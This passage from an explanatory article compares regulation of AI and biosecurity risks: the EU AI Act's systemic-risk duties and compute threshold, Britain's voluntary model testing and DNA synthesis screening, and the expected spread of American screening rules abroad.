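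The European Union has gone further than any American government. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as one of four types of risk they must always examine. The law presumes that a model is covered by these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's but still too high to include most biological design tools.

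Britain has relied on testing and voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for biological and chemical dangers, usually by agreement with the developers, and has no power to stop a release. Britain's 2024 guidance on synthesis screening is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory biosecurity rules for biotechnology companies as part of a wider law to promote the industry.

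Hopkins expects American screening rules to spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories will have to meet them. If so, the grant conditions could change how DNA companies in Europe or Asia treat their customers, even though the conditions don't cover private buyers in the United States.
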